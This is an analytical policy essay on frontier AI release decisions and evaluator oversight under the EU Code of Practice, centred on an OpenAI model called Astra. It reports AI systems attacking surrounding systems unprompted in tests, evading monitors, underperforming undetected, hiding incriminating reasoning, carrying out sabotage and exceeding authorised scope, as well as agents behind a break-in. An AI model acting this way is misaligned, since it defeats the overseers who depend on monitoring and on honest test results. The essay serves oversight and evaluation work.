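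Automated filters and reviews of suspicious accounts back up the model's refusals. If the filters stopped 90% of what got past the refusals, the attacker's chance of success over ten attempts would fall to about 8%. But that assumes the refusals and filters fail independently, and a well-disguised request might get past both. The most useful figure for the decision would be the whole system's failure rate against skilled attackers, because real attackers face all the safeguards together.

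OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might attack something without being asked. It gave the model the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and checked whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If there were 100 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

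The last layer is monitoring, in which automated systems check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. On 3 September, the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that this layer had become less reliable. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could perform below its ability without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

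OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model leaves fewer signs of misbehaviour in its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this problem, because doing so weakens its case for release.

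OpenAI released Astra that day after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The evidence clearly changed the timing, the safeguards and who could use which abilities. It is harder to tell what result would have stopped the release altogether, because "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism of the 2025 version of the policy, finding it very unclear how much assurance would suffice.

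The same critic considers misuse of hosted models a fairly low-stakes risk, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a good argument for releasing a model in stages, but it is weaker if the first misuse is already serious or the company is slow to notice. For example, OpenAI took a week to link the main break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

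A later decision suggests that behavioural tests can lead a company to stop a release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This finding was about the model's propensities, while OpenAI's published tiers mostly describe what a model can do, so a company that relied on such tiers alone could have missed the reason for stopping.

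### Safety cases

Under a capability threshold, a company can argue for releasing a model because it has found no sign of a dangerous ability. Once that argument fails, the company needs positive reasons to believe the model is safe enough. A safety case sets out those reasons in a structured argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

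The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. For Astra, the main claim might be that the released version adds no more than a stated amount to the risk of severe cyberattacks. The table shows this claim divided into smaller ones, with the evidence OpenAI published.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Question for a reviewer |
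|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get the advanced abilities from the public version | 91.5% refusals in tests with jailbreaks, plus filters and red-teaming | How often does the whole system fail, and after how many hours of skilled work? |
| The model won't attack anything on its own | No attempts in the tests based on ExploitGym | Would it behave the same way if it did not suspect a test? |
| If it did, monitoring would stop it in time | Monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools | How far can OpenAI rely on monitors that the model can sometimes evade? |
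| The people with full access won't misuse it | Only a small group of testers has it at first | How did OpenAI choose them, and can anyone steal their accounts? |

Writing the argument this way makes its gaps visible. The second and third claims both depend on OpenAI's ability to see what the model is doing, so if Astra can hide its intentions, both protections weaken at once. The main claim also requires a defined level of acceptable risk, which OpenAI has not published.

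The writers of a safety case set out to prove a claim, so a second team should write the case against release, and the decision-maker should read both.

The Code already requires much of what a safety case contains. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how the provider reached its decision. It must also list the conditions that would undermine this justification, and these can arise quickly. On 29 September, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A justification that assumes people use a chatbot for an hour at a time may not hold for agents that run continuously.

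### Changing the thresholds

Companies can also change the rules as their models approach a limit. In an early comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of three developers all set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

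The case for this is that one company's pause may achieve little if a less careful rival takes the lead. Companies also wrote their early thresholds when they knew much less about the models, and promising to keep a badly placed threshold doesn't make it right. Koessler and colleagues see a danger in locking in safeguards too early. Rewriting a policy can also make it stricter. For example, OpenAI added monitoring and alignment requirements in August while Astra was still under assessment.

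However, a promise to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, and outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company can withdraw at that point. Making the promise conditional on what competitors do also makes the decision depend on something other than the model's danger, so the same level of danger could be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next.

The Code lets a provider change its Framework and requires some changes. A provider must review its Framework at least once a year after release, and every update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. But a new Framework isn't due until two weeks before the model goes on the market, when the provider will know most test results. To remove the temptation to fit the criteria to those results, a provider could judge any model already in testing under both the old and the new criteria, and report both outcomes to the AI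 Office.

### Comparisons with competitors and older models

A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released something just as dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced one that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for such a clause is that attackers will use the rival's model, so a second company's restrictions would inconvenience its customers without protecting anyone. The Code applies similar reasoning to theft, exempting a provider from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one anybody can download.

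It is hard to decide what baseline to compare a model with. Suppose there would be 0.30 successful attacks on hospitals a year without AI, and each company is allowed to add up to 0.1. Five companies release models one after another, and each adds 0.09 to the level it finds. Every release passes, but the total rises to 0.75 attacks a year, two and a half times the original level. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

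In July 2026, the AI Office told the Code's signatories that they could use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This is sensible, but it leaves open how a provider would prove that a rival's model is equally dangerous. Because the rival is unlikely to share its test results, the provider would have to test the rival's product itself and show that attackers could really use that product instead of the provider's.

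Providers can also compare a new model with an older one that they consider safe. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk only if the provider foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher than the older one on suitable light benchmarks, and no known difference between them would materially increase the risk. The provider can then skip some of the work, including outside tests of that risk. This spares companies from repeating a costly assessment for a smaller or cheaper version of the same model.

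Comparing a new model with an older one is only as reliable as the older model's assessment. A model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, if there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Benchmarks can also fail to show a difference in capability. If both models score 100% on a test such as ExploitBench, the newer one meets the condition on scores even if it is far more capable. A provider should therefore exclude any benchmark on which the older model scores close to the maximum.

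Small increases in capability can also add up. The Code lets providers disregard those that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten increases of 2% would produce a model about 22% more capable than the first. Comparing each model with the last one that was fully assessed would catch the cumulative increase.

### Who may decide what is acceptable

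Setting a threshold for AI risk requires judging how much a life is worth, how to weigh medical advances against possible disasters, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgements. If a model is used in a cyberattack on a hospital, many of the people at risk will never have used the model and will have no say in the company that made it.

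Regulators usually set such a limit by looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying the limits of other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Limits vary widely between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Weighing the costs and benefits of AI is hard because many benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may not appear in a company's revenue.

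An official number would also be hard to enforce. A regulator would need expertise, and perhaps its own estimate, to check the provider's risk estimate. When estimates are as uncertain as those for the hospital attack, a provider could often find a defensible calculation that put the risk just below the limit.

Those are good reasons against basing release decisions automatically on a number yet, but companies already make the same judgements every time they release a model, usually without stating them. The AI Office could start by requiring each provider to state in its Framework the probability of a severe incident it would accept. It could then compare the answers and ask the providers with the highest figures to explain them. Parliament and the public could debate these figures before a regulator had to choose a limit.

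## Who checks the assessment

The provider that assesses a model also profits from releasing it, so even an honest provider may prefer the more convenient reading of an unclear result. The Code therefore assigns some of the checking to people inside the company who don't run its research or products, and some to outside evaluators and the AI Office.

### Separate responsibilities inside the company

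Commitment 8 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. A provider is presumed to have done this properly if it follows the arrangement in the table, as appropriate to its models' risks.

| Responsibility | Task | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the whole process | A board committee or an independent council |
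| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help with the process and check it, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help |

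The most useful rule here is that the chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. Otherwise, the person with a launch target to meet would also be in charge of the tests that could delay the launch. The separation is only partial, because both executives may report to the same chief executive. The Code does not repeat the rule for small and medium-sized companies, so one person might do both jobs there.

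The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist. A checklist can confirm that a company has a risk officer, but not whether anyone listens to her. Knowing how often she objected to a release and what happened next would be more informative. The AI Office can ask for this information because Commitment 10 requires providers to keep track of the key decisions in their assessments.

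The Code also asks providers to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it suggests include anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from staff even if the dismissals were justified.

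### Independent evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires a provider to have outside evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security.

The provider must give outside evaluators what its own testers get. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its chain of thought, the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and earlier test results. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on the same questions.

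The Code's guideline of 20 business days for most tests also applies to outside evaluators. They have had from less than a week to more than 20 business days, and some reviewers have had no access before release. An evaluator with a few days can run ready-made tests, but probably can't design new ones for a model with unusual abilities.

A provider is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exemption in its Model Report. A provider could qualify for this second exemption by offering a low fee and an impossible deadline, then truthfully reporting that nobody suitable had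 applied. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms of the offer.

It is also unclear how much money an evaluator can take from a provider and remain independent. Evaluators have to be paid, but one that earns half its income from a single company has a strong reason not to upset it. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts were positive overall, but raised concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. A public score would help because the provider currently picks its own evaluator and only has to explain its choice.

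In the survey of 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, between 62 and 87 per cent, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. But the survey asked them to assume that the audits were legally required, carried out well and overseen by competent regulators, so it doesn't show that the audits companies currently arrange are effective.

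### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outsider who tests only the finished model will miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it supplies such evaluations, but the incident supports it, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage.

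Embedded evaluators work inside the company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The table shows the main arrangements since then.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Examine how Anthropic builds and uses its models | Anthropic pays; Accenture is already a business partner |
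| Anthropic | METR | Research and risk assessment | Six researchers with employee-level access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
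| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Accenture's independence is the most doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee by publishing something damaging about Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would avoid this problem.

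METR's access at Anthropic is broader, but its team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. In the Hugging Face incident alone, the agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, six people would need about five weeks of full-time work to read them all. Evaluators will have to use AI tools or read samples for much of this work, so they need to report what they left unread.

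The main dispute at OpenAI is over access. The company announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

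This restriction is serious because an employee may know about a failed test or an ignored warning that isn't in any document the evaluators have thought to request, and is less likely to mention it if the company will know about the conversation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right based on the published terms.

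The rules on publication are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the conditions of the evaluation as essential. With that explanation, readers can at least tell whether the evaluators found no problem or were unable to check for one.

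These projects also cover only part of what the Code requires. They focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are relevant mainly to loss of control. They provide little evidence about whether the released model helps someone make a weapon or manipulate voters, and OpenAI still needs outside tests of those risks.

In January 2027, the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what evaluators should see, on what grounds a provider may delay or redact their reports, and who should settle disputes about scope. It also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and of rotating individual evaluators, so that they don't become too close to the company or hope for a job there.

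### What the record contains

The Model Report is the AI Office's main source of information about a model. It must contain the reasons for release, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all test results relevant to understanding the risks. The provider must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's ability, and how the scores compare with human scores, where such a comparison applies. The report also includes any available reports by outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

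For each relevant test, the provider must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let a reviewer notice problems that don't show up in a score, such as refusals or cheating. But five samples reveal only common problems, as the table shows.

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
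| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so for an important test. It would also be safer for the AI Office to choose the runs itself, for instance by picking numbers from a complete list, because otherwise it has to trust that the provider chose at random.

The report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may first send a short interim report with its reasons for proceeding, then send the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not see the test results until three weeks after customers get the model.

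The public gets a summary at most. The summary only needs to include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the provider may remove sensitive commercial information. For similarly safe or safer models, the provider doesn't have to publish a summary. Outside researchers usually can't check a conclusion from such a summary, so public confidence depends on the AI Office and the evaluators.

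Reporting standards could make the public documents more useful without revealing dangerous details. STREAM, which researchers proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological risks, lists what a model report should contain, including how a test relates to a threat, how testers scored it, and how people performed on it. AISI has published principles that call for a separate description of each test, estimates of uncertainty, and main findings that non-specialists can understand. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends that evaluators explain how far their results apply to other settings. A company can follow all of this and still run a weak test, but readers would find the weakness more easily.

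Comparing companies on the same points also helps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the Code's requirements for outside testing. The eight developers include Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have not signed the Code.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers and dealt with the AI Office directly, so his date may be more reliable.

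According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

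The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many loss-of-control incidents they had had, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose members have served since June, contributed some of the questions. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information in late November.

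These are sensible questions, but the companies under investigation supply the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking test results and the computing power used. The AI Office could begin by repeating a few tests from each Model Report, chosen after the report arrives. Because providers wouldn't know in advance which tests would be repeated, they would have reason to be careful with all of them.

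Others can supply information that the provider leaves out. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, which has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code called for such a channel in July 2025. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, recruit faster and pay better, because people able to check a frontier laboratory can usually earn more working for one.

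### Disclosure in the United States

American law relies more on publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the Act doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

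California's law may give Californians a summary that the EU's Code would let a provider keep private, but it doesn't require companies to hand over the test results that the AI Office gets. Combining the two approaches would be better than either alone, because publication lets outsiders find errors and confidential access lets a regulator check the evidence.

Authorities can also go to court after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court may obtain internal documents that no evaluator has seen, but litigation will probably take years. OpenAI also presents its embedded evaluations as support for its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

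### Capacity, security and cost

There may not be enough qualified evaluators to do what the Code asks. If 15 providers each released three models a year and every model needed outside tests of the four specified risks, there would be 180 evaluations a year. If 20 organisations shared these equally and each evaluation took one team 20 business days, a single team at each organisation would be busy for 180 business days a year. This is feasible, but it leaves little room for additional risks, embedded work or a rise in the number of covered models. The AI Office could reserve the longest evaluations for models with new abilities and let evaluators share tests and software.

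Access also creates a security risk. An evaluator with a version of the model that has few safeguards is an attractive target for thieves, and may have weaker defences than the provider. The Code addresses this with security requirements and background checks. Evaluators can also work on the provider's premises, as some of OpenAI's now do, so that the model never leaves the provider's systems. But the provider then controls the computers, the logs and who can enter. Evaluators who work this way should be able to keep their own records and publish a list of the access they were refused.

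A more basic objection is that auditors may check paperwork instead of safety. A company could have the right committees and a complete Model Report, yet rely on a test that measures the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly answers this objection by having evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. If a company claims that its monitor would catch a model that sabotages code, evaluators can insert disguised sabotage and count how often the monitor reacts. This approach covers only the claims that the company has made or the evaluators have thought to ask about. Apollo also warns that evaluations will achieve little if the findings do not affect the company's decisions.

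Cost matters less to the largest developers than to smaller ones. The Code lets small and medium-sized providers shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with outside testing. Who pays the evaluator matters more than the amount. Providers could pay into a common fund, and the AI Office or another public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from it. An evaluator could then publish a bad result without losing its next contract from the same company. The fund would still need rules to stop providers from influencing the choice of evaluators. Evaluators that also sell other services to AI companies could still lose that business over a bad result.
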